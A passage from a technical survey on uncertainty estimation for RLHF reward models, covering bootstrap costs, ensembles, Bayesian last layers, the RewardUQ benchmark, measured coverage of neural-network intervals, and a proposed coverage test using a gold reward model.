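Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The table assumes 1,000 tokens for each prompt with one answer, a single pass through the data, and a GPU that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

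| Reward model | GPU-hours for one run | GPU-hours for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B, 80,000 comparisons | 5 | 5,000 |
| INF-ORM, 70B, 80,000 comparisons | 47 | 47,000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, 26 million comparisons | 1,700 | 1.7 million |
| WorldPM, 72B, 15 million comparisons | 9,000 | 9 million |

A large laboratory can afford to bootstrap the first model, since this costs about as much as training the third model three times. A bootstrap is hard to justify for the largest datasets. El Karoui and Purdom describe 1,000 resamples as the usual minimum for 95% intervals. If the estimate is approximately normal, a developer can use the standard deviation of the refits instead of their percentiles, and 25 refits are enough to estimate that standard deviation to within about 14%.

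Averaging the same refits can improve predictions. Tiomoko, Cherkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Bootstrap Ensemble Classifiers*, calculate the error rate of such averages for a linear classifier when the number of features and the amount of data grow together. Their formula helps developers choose the penalty and the number of refits, but it does not show how far one answer's score is from the truth.

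Even with unlimited computing power, it is unclear what the spread across fully retrained networks would measure. The first model in the table has 100,000 weights per comparison, and the bootstrap is already inconsistent for linear models with two parameters per observation. If each run starts from different random weights or processes the data in a different order, the spread includes that randomness too.

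Refitting only the head takes far less compute. For the first model, computing and storing the features takes about two GPU-hours, and a thousand logistic regressions add roughly 1% to that. The developer can also resample people instead of comparisons, keeping each person's comparisons together to account for their dependence. But in Liu, Lu and Sun's application, this would leave only 1,500 independent units for 2,048 weights, so the classical justification would no longer apply.

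If the developer tuned the features on the same comparisons used to fit the head, bootstrapping the head alone misses the variation in the features, just as the classical formula does. In the earlier example where training picks the best of 20 irrelevant features, bootstrapping the chosen feature's weight would not lower the 64% error rate, because every refit keeps the feature that happened to fit the noise.

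The developer can avoid this by tuning the network on one half of the comparisons and bootstrapping the head on the other half. The interval then describes the best head for those particular features, and it is based on half as many comparisons per weight. It still does not measure how much the rewards would change if the developer tuned the features on different data.

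## Ensembles and Bayesian heads for reward models

Retraining a large reward model hundreds of times costs too much for most developers. A cheaper option is to train several small variants of one model, or to use a formula to calculate the uncertainty of its last layer. Developers use these uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to collect next, or to lower the scores of answers with uncertain rewards when they train a language model against the reward.

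Most of these methods give each answer an estimated reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, then form the interval $r \pm \beta u$ with a multiplier $\beta$ that the developer chooses. The 95% Wald interval has the same form, with the classical standard error as $u$ and $\beta = 1.96$.

### How the methods produce an interval

*RewardUQ* compares four methods:

| Method | What varies | Members |
|---|---|---|
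| MLP heads | small networks with two layers of 128 neurons, on shared frozen features | 20 |
| Low-rank adapters | adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head | 8 |
| Dropout | which features are switched off at prediction time | 20 |
| Laplace approximation | nothing (a formula for one linear head) | 1 |

For the first three, $r$ is the mean of the members' scores and $u$ is their standard deviation. If five heads score an answer 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.8, then $r = 2.2$ and $u = 0.38$, and a multiplier of 2 gives an interval of 1.44 to 2.96.

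*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies dropout to the last layer of a reward network during training and leaves it on afterwards, so repeated passes over the same input give different rewards. The dropout version in *RewardUQ* trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward head, and computes an answer's reward from how much training has raised that answer's probability.

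The Laplace approximation starts from a prior in which each weight of a linear head is normal with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. It replaces the posterior distribution with a normal one centred on the fitted weights, which gives

$$u = \sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}, \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta h_i \Delta h_i^\top + \lambda I .$$

Without $\lambda$, $H$ is the total Fisher information, and $u$ is the standard error in the Wald interval if the feature difference $\Delta h$ replaces $h$. In the example with 400 comparisons, the standard error is 0.109 for the Wald interval and 0.108 for the Laplace interval with $\lambda = 1$. So when the comparisons provide plenty of information about every direction, the Laplace interval has nearly the same coverage as the Wald interval and fails for the same reasons, such as dependent comparisons.

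*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends either an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer of this kind. The Bayesian last layer needs only one pass through the network per answer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) instead applies the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters. There, the prior sets the variance in directions without information, as damping does.

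*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ from the formula for $u$, to reduce the computation needed for updates. These factors are at most 1/4, so omitting them at least halves $u$ wherever the data outweigh the prior. *RewardUQ* also multiplies $u$ by 0.5 to set the half-width of its interval. In the worked example, $u$ becomes $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ and the interval for the weight is $0.847 \pm 0.025$, while the Wald interval is $0.847 \pm 0.214$. The narrower interval would contain the true weight only about 18% of the time. This doesn't contradict *RewardUQ*, which attaches no coverage level to its intervals, but readers should not treat them as 95% intervals.

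The printed formulas also use $\lambda$ on two different scales. The training loss averages over comparisons, whereas $H$ sums over them, so with 62,000 comparisons the prior used in the fit is 62,000 times as strong as the prior used in the variance. A feature that equals 1 for every answer cancels from every comparison, so its weight has no bearing on which answer is better, and only the prior constrains it. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this feature adds a standard deviation of 10 to each reward under the printed variance formula, and 0.04 under a formula that matches the fit.

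### Identical heads

Suppose a developer trains ten linear heads on the same frozen features and comparisons, each from a different random start. If the feature differences vary in every direction, the Bradley-Terry loss is strictly convex, so it has at most one minimum. Unless the data are separated, a minimum exists, and all ten heads reach it if trained to convergence.

In the worked example, all ten heads would give a weight of 0.847, so $u = 0$ and the interval has zero width. Yet a new dataset of 400 comparisons would typically move the weight by about 0.11. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that a linear regression ensemble also collapses to a single estimate without random priors or resampled data.

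If training stops early, the heads do differ, but their spread reflects how much training is left. Suppose the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer takes gradient steps of size 0.1. Each step removes about 2% of the remaining distance, so the spread is about 0.12 after 100 steps and 0.014 after 200. The spread at 100 steps is close to the correct standard error only by coincidence. With 40,000 comparisons, the spread at 100 steps would still be 0.12, but the correct standard error would be 0.011.

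Members of real ensembles also differ in ways that do not affect any preference. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. *RewardUQ* lists their method among ensembles of linear heads on a pretrained network. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the variance of the preferred answer's score averaged 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 20, while the variance of the difference between the two answers' scores averaged 0.09 (standard deviations of about 2.2 and 0.3). Most of the disagreement is therefore an offset that both answers share, which cancels when their scores are subtracted. On ordinary chat questions the variances were 4.22 and 2.37, so the members also disagreed about how much better one answer was.

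A developer should therefore compute the spread of the difference between the two rewards. *RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero, which limits the offsets. Its hyperparameter search dropped this penalty for the MLP heads on three of ten starting models.

### Putting the spread back

Resampling the comparisons for each head restores the sampling error but doesn't capture uncertainty about a feature that never varies in the data, such as the number of sources in the earlier example, where both answers in every pair cite the same number. Pulling each head towards its own random starting weights captures that uncertainty but doesn't restore the sampling error. The table uses a quadratic approximation to the loss near its minimum, with starting weights drawn from a prior with standard deviation 1.

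| Ensemble of linear heads | Spread, one more worked example | Spread, one more source |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled comparisons, common start | 0.109 | 0 |
| Random pulls, same comparisons | 0.012 | 1 |
| Random pulls and resampled comparisons | 0.108 | 1 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.108 | 1 |

The fourth row matches the posterior because its two sources of variance add up to the posterior variance. If the data contain total information $i$ about a weight and the prior has precision $\delta$, resampling contributes a variance of $i/(i+\delta)^2$ and the random pull contributes $\delta/(i+\delta)^2$, which sum to $1/(i+\delta)$. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that the match is exact for linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior.

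*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) analyses random pulls without resampling. These pulls recover the posterior exactly in some cases, including when the data contain no information about a weight, as in the last column. Ordinary weight decay would pull every head towards zero there and leave no spread. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) gives this loss of diversity as a reason for using separate random targets.

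A wider distribution of starting weights cannot replace resampling. It would have to be about nine times as wide to give the correct spread for a worked example, which would make the spread for a source nine times too large. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove more generally that an ensemble with the correct mean and random priors but no resampling can match the posterior only if the data are equally informative in all directions. Language-model features are far from meeting this condition.

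*RewardUQ* trains all its MLP heads on the same comparisons, with a penalty that pulls each head towards its random starting weights. With 4,096 features, each head has about 541,000 weights. At the strongest setting, the penalty corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 2.1 per weight, but the first layer's starting weights have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The heads therefore don't start as draws from the prior that the penalty implies, so their spread has no exact Bayesian meaning, even in the linear approximation.

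For nonlinear networks, Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each ensemble member's output and train the member so that the sum fits the data. With enough capacity, the members agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. In classification experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that prior functions considerably improve joint predictions for several inputs. Resampling the training data improved them further when some inputs had much noisier labels than others.

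Dropout fails even the linear test. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating every data point any number of times leaves the spread of its predictions unchanged. In the worked example with a dropout rate of 10%, the fully trained head predicts 0.847 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.25, and it would be the same with 40,000 comparisons.

### More weights than comparisons

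MLP heads and adapters have many minima, so ensemble members initialized differently learn different functions even from identical data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyzes what the spread of the members' predictions measures in a simplified case, where each member has its own set of random features, with more features than data points, and a trained last layer that fits every label exactly.

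They prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared change in a prediction if one member became infinitely wide. This variance measures the effect of adding capacity and is in general neither a sampling variance nor a posterior variance. At a training point, all members make the same prediction, however noisy the label was. If the random features were normally distributed, the variance would be proportional to that of a standard Bayesian model, but the features of real networks are not normally distributed. The theory covers squared loss with little or no penalty, so it applies to reward models only by analogy.

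The adapters in an ensemble are also too similar to one another. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that random initialization alone gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and adds a term to the loss that rewards differences between adapters. The spread of the ensemble's predictions then depends on how much weight the developer gives that term.

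A developer could capture both sources of variation by resampling the data and training an ensemble on each resample. With 25 resamples and five networks each, this takes 125 training runs. Huang and colleagues also warn that the two sources are hard to separate because they depend on each other.

### Errors that all members share

The standard deviation across ensemble members measures only the part of the error that differs between them. Suppose 20 members have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two members are equally correlated. The table shows how often the interval $r \pm 2u$ contains the true reward, ignoring the noise in $u$.

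| Correlation between members' errors | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 16% |

When the errors are uncorrelated, averaging removes most of the error, so the interval is over four times as wide as necessary. Its coverage is correct only when the correlation is near one half, and we cannot determine the correlation from the scores alone.

The correlation between ensemble members' errors is probably high for reward models. Heads on the same frozen features all lack whatever information those features leave out. If annotators prefer padded answers, every member learns the same bonus for length. In the example with two groups of annotators, every member would rank B above A.

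*Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows that pretraining also causes shared errors. It compares reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with reward models fine-tuned from networks pretrained with different random seeds. When one reward model was used to pick the best of several summaries, models with the same pretraining also overrated the chosen summary, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. The members of an ensemble built from a single pretrained network would therefore disagree little about an answer that they all overrate.

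### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* trains the four methods on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). It starts from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. It uses the adapter and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. All results are for RewardBench.

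A ranking score rewards predictions that are confident and correct, and penalises those that are confident and wrong. Let $T$ and $F$ be the shares of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the shares that are also confident. The score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}.$$

A model that is right 80% of the time, and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones, scores $0.476 - 0.111 = 0.365$.

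The Laplace head scores highest in most settings but falls behind the MLP heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model matters more than the method. The Laplace and MLP heads use frozen features, while adapters and dropout can adapt the network to the task and do better on general Qwen3 models. On Skywork models, the methods make more correct predictions and assign high confidence to a larger share of them, and the Laplace and MLP heads gain the most. Larger models bring diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

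These rankings only partly reflect the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because a better starting model raises the score through accuracy alone. The methods also use different multipliers, 0.5 for the Laplace head and 2 for MLP heads and dropout, and the multiplier directly affects how many predictions count as confident. In the Skywork results, the Laplace interval counts only the new comparisons and treats the features, which were learned from 26 million earlier comparisons, as known exactly.

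### What bound calibration measures

*RewardUQ* also checks the bounds on preference probabilities. It sorts pairs into groups by their lower bound and computes the expected bound calibration error,

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(\bar l_m - f_m,\; 0\big),$$

where $n_m$ is the number of pairs in group $m$, $\bar l_m$ is their average lower bound and $f_m$ is the share in which the first answer won. Each pair appears in both orders, so the upper bounds give the same value. In choosing settings, *RewardUQ* first required an EBCE below 0.01 and an ordinary calibration error below 0.05, and then took the highest ranking score. On RewardBench, the EBCE stayed below 0.01 for the two starting models it examines most closely and typically below 0.04 overall, with a sharp rise for MLP heads on the largest Qwen3 model.

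EBCE penalises only bounds that are too tight, so an interval from 0 to 1 for every pair would have an EBCE of zero. The ranking score discourages such intervals by rewarding confidence, but it does not compare their width with the actual error.

A model can also meet the EBCE threshold without estimating uncertainty. If every lower bound equals the prediction, the EBCE is half the ordinary calibration error, because each overestimate for a pair in one order is an underestimate when the order is reversed. Such a model would pass if its calibration error were below 0.02.

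Averaging within groups can hide errors on individual pairs. Suppose the true probability that annotators prefer the first answer is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.5 for the other half, and a model gives every pair the interval 0.65 to 0.75. The first answer wins 70% of the time overall, so the EBCE is zero, even though the interval doesn't contain the true probability for any pair. Even if every interval did contain the true probability, it would only describe annotators' choices, and annotators may not always choose the better answer.

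Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, obtain a coverage guarantee for a different target, the rating that an answer receives. Their reward model predicts a range of possible ratings, and they set its width by conformal prediction, using held-out answers with known ratings. With 999 held-out answers, the 95% interval uses the smallest width setting that covers the ratings of 950 of them. The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, and for any number of weights. It applies on average over answers and requires new answers to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, a condition that soon fails as the language model changes during training.

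### From Gleave and Irving to 2026

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, reported the first clear negative result for ensembles of language reward models. They started each member from the same pretrained network with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on resampled comparisons of summaries. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the label of the one on which the members disagreed most, up to 4,096 labels. This was no better than choosing comparisons at random.

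To find out why, they trained another reward model on all the data and used it to generate labels, so they knew the true probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The average predictions were still well calibrated, which shows that an ensemble can be well calibrated even when its spread is a poor guide to where its errors are. They suspected that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one network, and suggested pretraining several networks.

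A weak correlation between estimated uncertainty and error does not by itself show that intervals have the wrong coverage. If every reward had the same standard error, a perfect uncertainty estimate would have no correlation with the error. If standard errors typically varied by a factor of about 1.6 around their median, a perfect estimate would have a correlation of only about 0.4. Conversely, a spread that ranked the errors well could still be ten times too small.

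Since then, ensembles have become useful for choosing which comparisons to label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) puts 100 MLP heads with fixed prior networks on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the heads' predicted probabilities differ most. When a prompt asked about the sentiment of a comment, the heads differed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

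With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Only part of this improvement came from the ensemble, because updating both models continuously, without using the heads' disagreement, already brought a large gain. A larger reward model also simulated the labels. The algorithm could choose among 120 pairs of newly written answers per prompt, whereas Gleave and Irving used a fixed pool of comparisons, which they cautioned might understate the benefit. This use did not require pretraining several networks. But the selection rule depends only on which pair has the largest spread, so it would choose the same comparisons if every spread were ten times too small.

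## Measured coverage of neural-network intervals

A coverage test shows whether intervals are wide enough by counting how often they contain the true value. Researchers have run such tests on small neural networks, but apparently never on a large reward model.

### How to test coverage

The researchers first choose a true function, so that they know the right answer for every input. They generate many datasets from it, then retrain the network and compute new intervals on each one. For each of a fixed set of inputs, they calculate the fraction of intervals that contain the true value. With $R$ datasets and a true coverage of $c$, this fraction estimates $c$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/R}$.

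*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, points out that coverage is only meaningful once it is clear what varies randomly between repetitions. For a neural network, this could be the labels, the inputs, or parts of training such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

A check that takes less compute counts how often one trained model's intervals contain the observed labels in one test set. This measures coverage of noisy labels rather than of the true values. Suppose the labels have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the network's predictions have unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. A correct 95% interval for the true value extends 0.59 on either side of the prediction, but it would contain only 43% of new labels.

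The reverse can happen too. If every prediction is too high by 0.5, with a random error of only 0.1, an interval of ±1.96 still contains 92% of the labels, but an interval of ±0.196 would almost never contain the true value.

Averaging coverage over a test set also hides differences between inputs. Overall coverage of 95% could mean 100% coverage for 19 out of 20 inputs and 0% for the other. Checking whether the interval contains the observed label does not work for preference data, because the label is either 0 or 1 and an interval of 65% to 74% for a win probability contains neither.

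### How often intervals contain the label

An early large study, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020), compared the label coverage of different methods on nine regression datasets and several image classification tasks. In regression, 95% intervals from variational inference, which approximates the posterior distribution of the weights with a simpler one, contained more than 95% of the labels on average. So did intervals from Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models of the whole function. Ordinary linear regression came close to 95%, while ensembles and dropout covered less than 95% and varied a lot between datasets.

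The ensembles' coverage fell short partly because of how their intervals were constructed. Kompa and colleagues trained 40 networks and used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their predictions as the ends of the interval. These percentiles reflect disagreement about the true function but not the noise in the labels. The dropout intervals, based on 200 predictions each, also omit label noise. The low coverage figures therefore don't show how well either method measures uncertainty about the function.

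For images, each model gave the smallest set of classes whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. On handwritten digits rotated by 15 degrees, the sets from all seven models still contained the right digit at least 95% of the time. Larger rotations reduced coverage for every model. Variational inference kept more of its coverage than the other methods, but only by giving larger sets. Overall, the methods did not maintain their coverage on data that differed from the training data.

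Conformal prediction sets for language models also lose coverage when conditions change after calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested these sets on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Coverage was within 2 percentage points of the 70% target when the conditions at calibration and at use matched. When they differed, coverage fell short by 15 to 22 points on average and by 21 to 31 points in the worst case. The sets also became smaller, so their size did not reveal the loss of coverage.

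*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) examined the intervals that language models state when asked to estimate a quantity. Their 95% intervals contained the right value only 9% to 44% of the time, although conformal calibration brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. These intervals are part of a model's answer, so their coverage does not measure how much a reward would change if developers retrained the reward model on new comparisons.

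### Retraining on simulated datasets

In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) measured coverage against a known true function. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to each of eight standard regression datasets and treated its predictions as the true function. They used a second forest to set the size of the label noise. They then generated 100 sets of new labels for the same inputs, retrained their networks on each set and measured coverage separately for every test input. The networks had three hidden layers, with 40, 30 and 20 neurons.

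Their method estimates the variance due to the data and the variance due to training separately. For the average prediction of $M$ networks trained on the same data, the total is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{M}.$$

The spread between the networks' predictions gives $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$. To estimate $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$, Sluijterman and colleagues save each network after 70% of its training, simulate new labels from its final predictions, and repeat the last 30% of training on those labels. Restarting from the saved network keeps it close to its original solution, so the change in its predictions mostly reflects the new labels. This takes 30% more training than an ordinary ensemble.

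In a simulation based on the strength of concrete, the estimated data variance was 6.0 and the estimated training variance was 6.5. The standard error of the average of five networks should therefore be $\sqrt{6.0 + 6.5/5} = 2.7$. The ordinary ensemble interval in this comparison instead uses the standard deviation of the five predictions, which would be about 2.3. This omits the data variance but also fails to divide the training variance by five, and these errors partly cancel. With many more networks they would cancel almost completely, but only because the two variances happen to be similar here.

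The table shows the typical error in the coverage of 80% intervals, measured as the root-mean-square difference from 80% across test inputs. Simulation noise alone would produce an error of about 4 percentage points.

| Method | Range across the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped deep ensemble | 9 to 33 points |
| Ordinary ensemble | 8 to 37 points |
| Dropout, with a learned dropout rate | 12 to 71 points |
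| Pairs bootstrap | 29 to 79 points |

The new method beat the ordinary ensemble on seven of the eight datasets, but an error of 33 points is still large. The coverage of an 80% interval can be too high by at most 20 points, so typical errors above 20 mean that the intervals missed the truth too often for at least some inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues found that at some inputs the predictions were off in the same direction in nearly every simulation, a bias that a variance estimate cannot detect. They used three hidden layers because networks with one had much more bias. The simulated truth may also have contributed, since it was a random forest, whose predictions change in sudden steps that small networks tend to smooth out.

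A separate experiment compared 50 networks trained on the same labels with 50 trained on different labels. With fewer than 5,000 data points, most of the variance came from the labels. This part of the variance shrank more slowly than the $1/n$ rate classical theory predicts, closer to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Why some bootstraps cover too often and others too rarely

Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, found the opposite problem with the ordinary bootstrap. Their networks estimate survival curves, which give the probability that a patient is still alive at each point in time. In every simulated setting, the bootstrap bands were too wide and contained the whole true curve too often. The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 patients, with 100 repetitions per setting.

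They attribute this to randomness in training. Suppose the data and training contribute independent errors to a network's prediction, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. The correct variance is then $v_1 + v_2$. The ordinary bootstrap measures how far each retrained network is from the original one, but each network has its own training noise, so the result is $v_1 + 2v_2$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equal, the interval is 22% too wide, and a nominal 95% interval covers the truth 98% of the time.

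Ben Arie and Gorfine instead measure distances from the average of 100 networks trained on the original data, because that average has almost no training noise. This brought coverage reasonably close to the target. Each band requires 300 training runs, 100 for the average and 200 for the bootstrap, so testing one setting took 30,000 runs. Measuring the spread of the retrained networks around their own average would also avoid counting the training noise twice, as long as resampling does not shift the average prediction.

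Their method assumes that bias is small compared with the random error. To keep the bias small, they chose a type of network with little bias and used deeper and wider versions for complicated curves. One setting needed six layers for good coverage.

Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2024) found coverage that was too low in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, and bias seems to be the reason. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 20,000 to 100,000 data points with 2 to 10 inputs, and generated 100 datasets for each setting. Nominal 95% intervals from the pairs bootstrap covered the true function 53% to 96% of the time. Those from a version of the residual bootstrap covered it 13% to 39% of the time.

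The exact figures are doubtful. In the first scenario with 20,000 data points, the pairs bootstrap covers the truth 82% of the time at the 90% level, 69% at 95% and 62% at 99%. Coverage cannot fall this way if the intervals come from the same refits, because the 99% interval then always contains the 90% interval. Either the networks differed between these runs or the results contain an error. Still, coverage was below the target in 43 of the 45 combinations of scenario, sample size and confidence level.

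Madrid Padilla and colleagues widen their intervals according to the prediction error on held-out data, and that error includes bias. Their 95% intervals covered the truth 95% to 96% of the time and were 14% to 33% as wide as the function's range. The guarantee is for a randomly chosen new input, so coverage can be low at particular inputs.

The next table shows how bias and errors in the variance combine. It assumes that the data and training contribute equally to the variance of one network's prediction, and gives bias in units of that prediction's standard error.

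| Bias | Training variance only | Correct variance | Training variance counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 1 | 64% | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 27% |

The same bootstrap method can therefore produce intervals that contain the true value too often when bias is small and far too rarely when it is large. More data can make coverage worse if the standard error shrinks faster than the bias.

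Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that common uncertainty estimates are incomplete for both reasons. In one experiment, they trained networks on 20 datasets with 10 random starts each to measure data variance and training variance separately. An ensemble of 10 networks captured only the training variance. Where the true function was hard to learn, the networks made similar wrong predictions, and the resulting error appeared in the ensemble's estimates as label noise.

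They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty. This is sensible for ensembles trained on a single dataset, but not for every method, since the ordinary bootstrap overestimated the uncertainty in Ben Arie and Gorfine's simulations.

### Fitting weights to an ensemble

Another way to reduce bias is to let the data decide how much each network counts. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with $w_i f_i$ Ensembles*, do this for density ratios, which measure how much more likely an observation is under one distribution than under another. They train $M$ networks $f_1, \dots, f_M$, freeze them, and model the logarithm of the ratio as

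$$\log r(x) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^M w_i f_i(x).$$

The method fits the weights $w_i$ on a separate dataset and computes their variance with the sandwich formula. The classical theory then needs to cover only $M + 1$ parameters, however large the networks are. It still requires that some choice of weights gives the true ratio, or comes close enough that the remaining bias is small compared with the standard error.

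In Benevedes and Thaler's first test, the two distributions were normal with means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a variance of 1, so the true log ratio was $0.2x$. The networks had one hidden layer of 32 neurons and were trained on 25,000 observations from each distribution. Benevedes and Thaler repeated this training 10 times and, for each set of networks, fitted the ensemble weights to 300 new datasets. Intervals from small ensembles contained the true value too rarely, but with 16 networks coverage was close to the target.

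A second test used simulated jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in a collider. The true density ratio was unknown, so Benevedes and Thaler measured coverage for a quantity they had set themselves, the share of quark jets in a mixed sample. Good coverage now required 32 networks, each trained on a resample of the full training data. Splitting the data into 32 parts worked less well, probably because each network had too little data. A simple average of the networks was biased, and its intervals contained the true share too rarely.

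These tests retrain only the weights that combine the networks for each new dataset, which takes much less compute than retraining every network. The intervals therefore describe uncertainty about the best combination of one particular set of networks. A developer could do the same with reward models by using the scores of 16 finished models as the features of a small reward head. With 1,000 new comparisons, the ratio of weights to comparisons would be 0.016, so the classical formulas should be accurate for the best combination of the 16 scores. However, errors that all 16 models share could remain.

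Coverage tests in physics also link low coverage to bias. In one application in *Many Wrongs Make a Right* (2026), 68% intervals covered the truth only about 40% of the time when the baseline model was wrong, and coverage recovered as a more flexible model came closer to the truth. In 2,000 simulated experiments in *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026), a method that sorted events into only three bins was biased, and its intervals covered the truth too rarely.

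In *NAE, Statistically* (2026), intervals for a network's density estimates contained the true density too rarely in every region of a two-dimensional example. The shortfall was generally larger where training data were sparse, but one region with plenty of data did worse than a region with less.

### A test for reward models

None of these studies used a reward model, and research on reward models has mostly measured things other than coverage. Liu, Lu and Sun measured true coverage, but only for a simulated reward with three features. *RewardUQ* checks whether the intervals of two answers overlap. Pan and colleagues report how accurately their model predicts ratings for the half of the answers it is most certain about. That result depends only on how the answers rank by uncertainty, not on the width of the intervals. They also prove that coverage approaches the target for each individual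 answer, but the proof assumes that the network's estimated distribution of ratings converges to the true one.

A direct test could use a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for the true reward. This setup has precedents. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measures the gap between a gold reward function and reward models retrained over several rounds. A coverage test would add an interval to each estimate and proceed as follows:

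1. Choose 1,000 pairs of answers for evaluation and record the gold reward difference for each pair. These differences are the true values.
2. Draw a new set of prompts and answers for training, and label each comparison at random with the Bradley-Terry probability that the gold rewards imply.
3. Train the reward model from its usual pretrained network, with a new random seed and the same rules for choosing settings and stopping.
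4. Compute an interval for the reward difference in each evaluation pair.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 100 trained models, and count for each pair how many of the 100 intervals contain the gold difference.

The labels must be random, because if the answer with the higher gold reward always won, the comparisons would show the order of the rewards but not the size of the differences. The gold model should also come from a different pretrained network than the model being tested. Otherwise the gold reward might be unusually easy for the tested model to learn, which would hide bias.

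If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error for one pair is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/100}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. Measured coverage of 70% for a pair chosen in advance would be clear evidence of failure, but 92% would not. Even if every interval had exactly 95% coverage, about four of the 1,000 pairs would have measured coverage of 88% or less by chance.

Average coverage over all pairs is more precise, but less so than if the pairs were independent, because all 1,000 intervals in one repetition come from the same trained model. If the correlation between hits on different pairs is 0.2, the standard error of the average is about 1 point, compared with 0.07 points for independent hits.

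The researchers should also report the bias, the standard deviation of the 100 estimates, and the average estimated standard error. Suppose the gold difference for a pair is 1.0, the estimates average 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the estimated standard error is 0.15. Coverage would be 47%. Correcting only the standard error would raise it to 83%, and removing only the bias would raise it to 67%.

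The basic test measures errors from limited data, training and the network's bias. It leaves out annotators who disagree systematically and comparisons that depend on one another. Researchers could add these by drawing labels from two gold models with different preferences, or by giving all comparisons from one simulated annotator a shared error. With two gold models, they would have to decide in advance which combination of their rewards counts as the truth.

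At the earlier estimate of 5 GPU-hours per run, 100 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 comparisons would take about 500 GPU-hours. A 0.6-billion-parameter model would need about 40. Testing a method that itself requires retraining takes much more compute. A bootstrap with 25 refits requires 26 runs per dataset, or about 13,000 GPU-hours across 100 datasets for the larger model.

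## Error bars for the accuracy of a finished reward model

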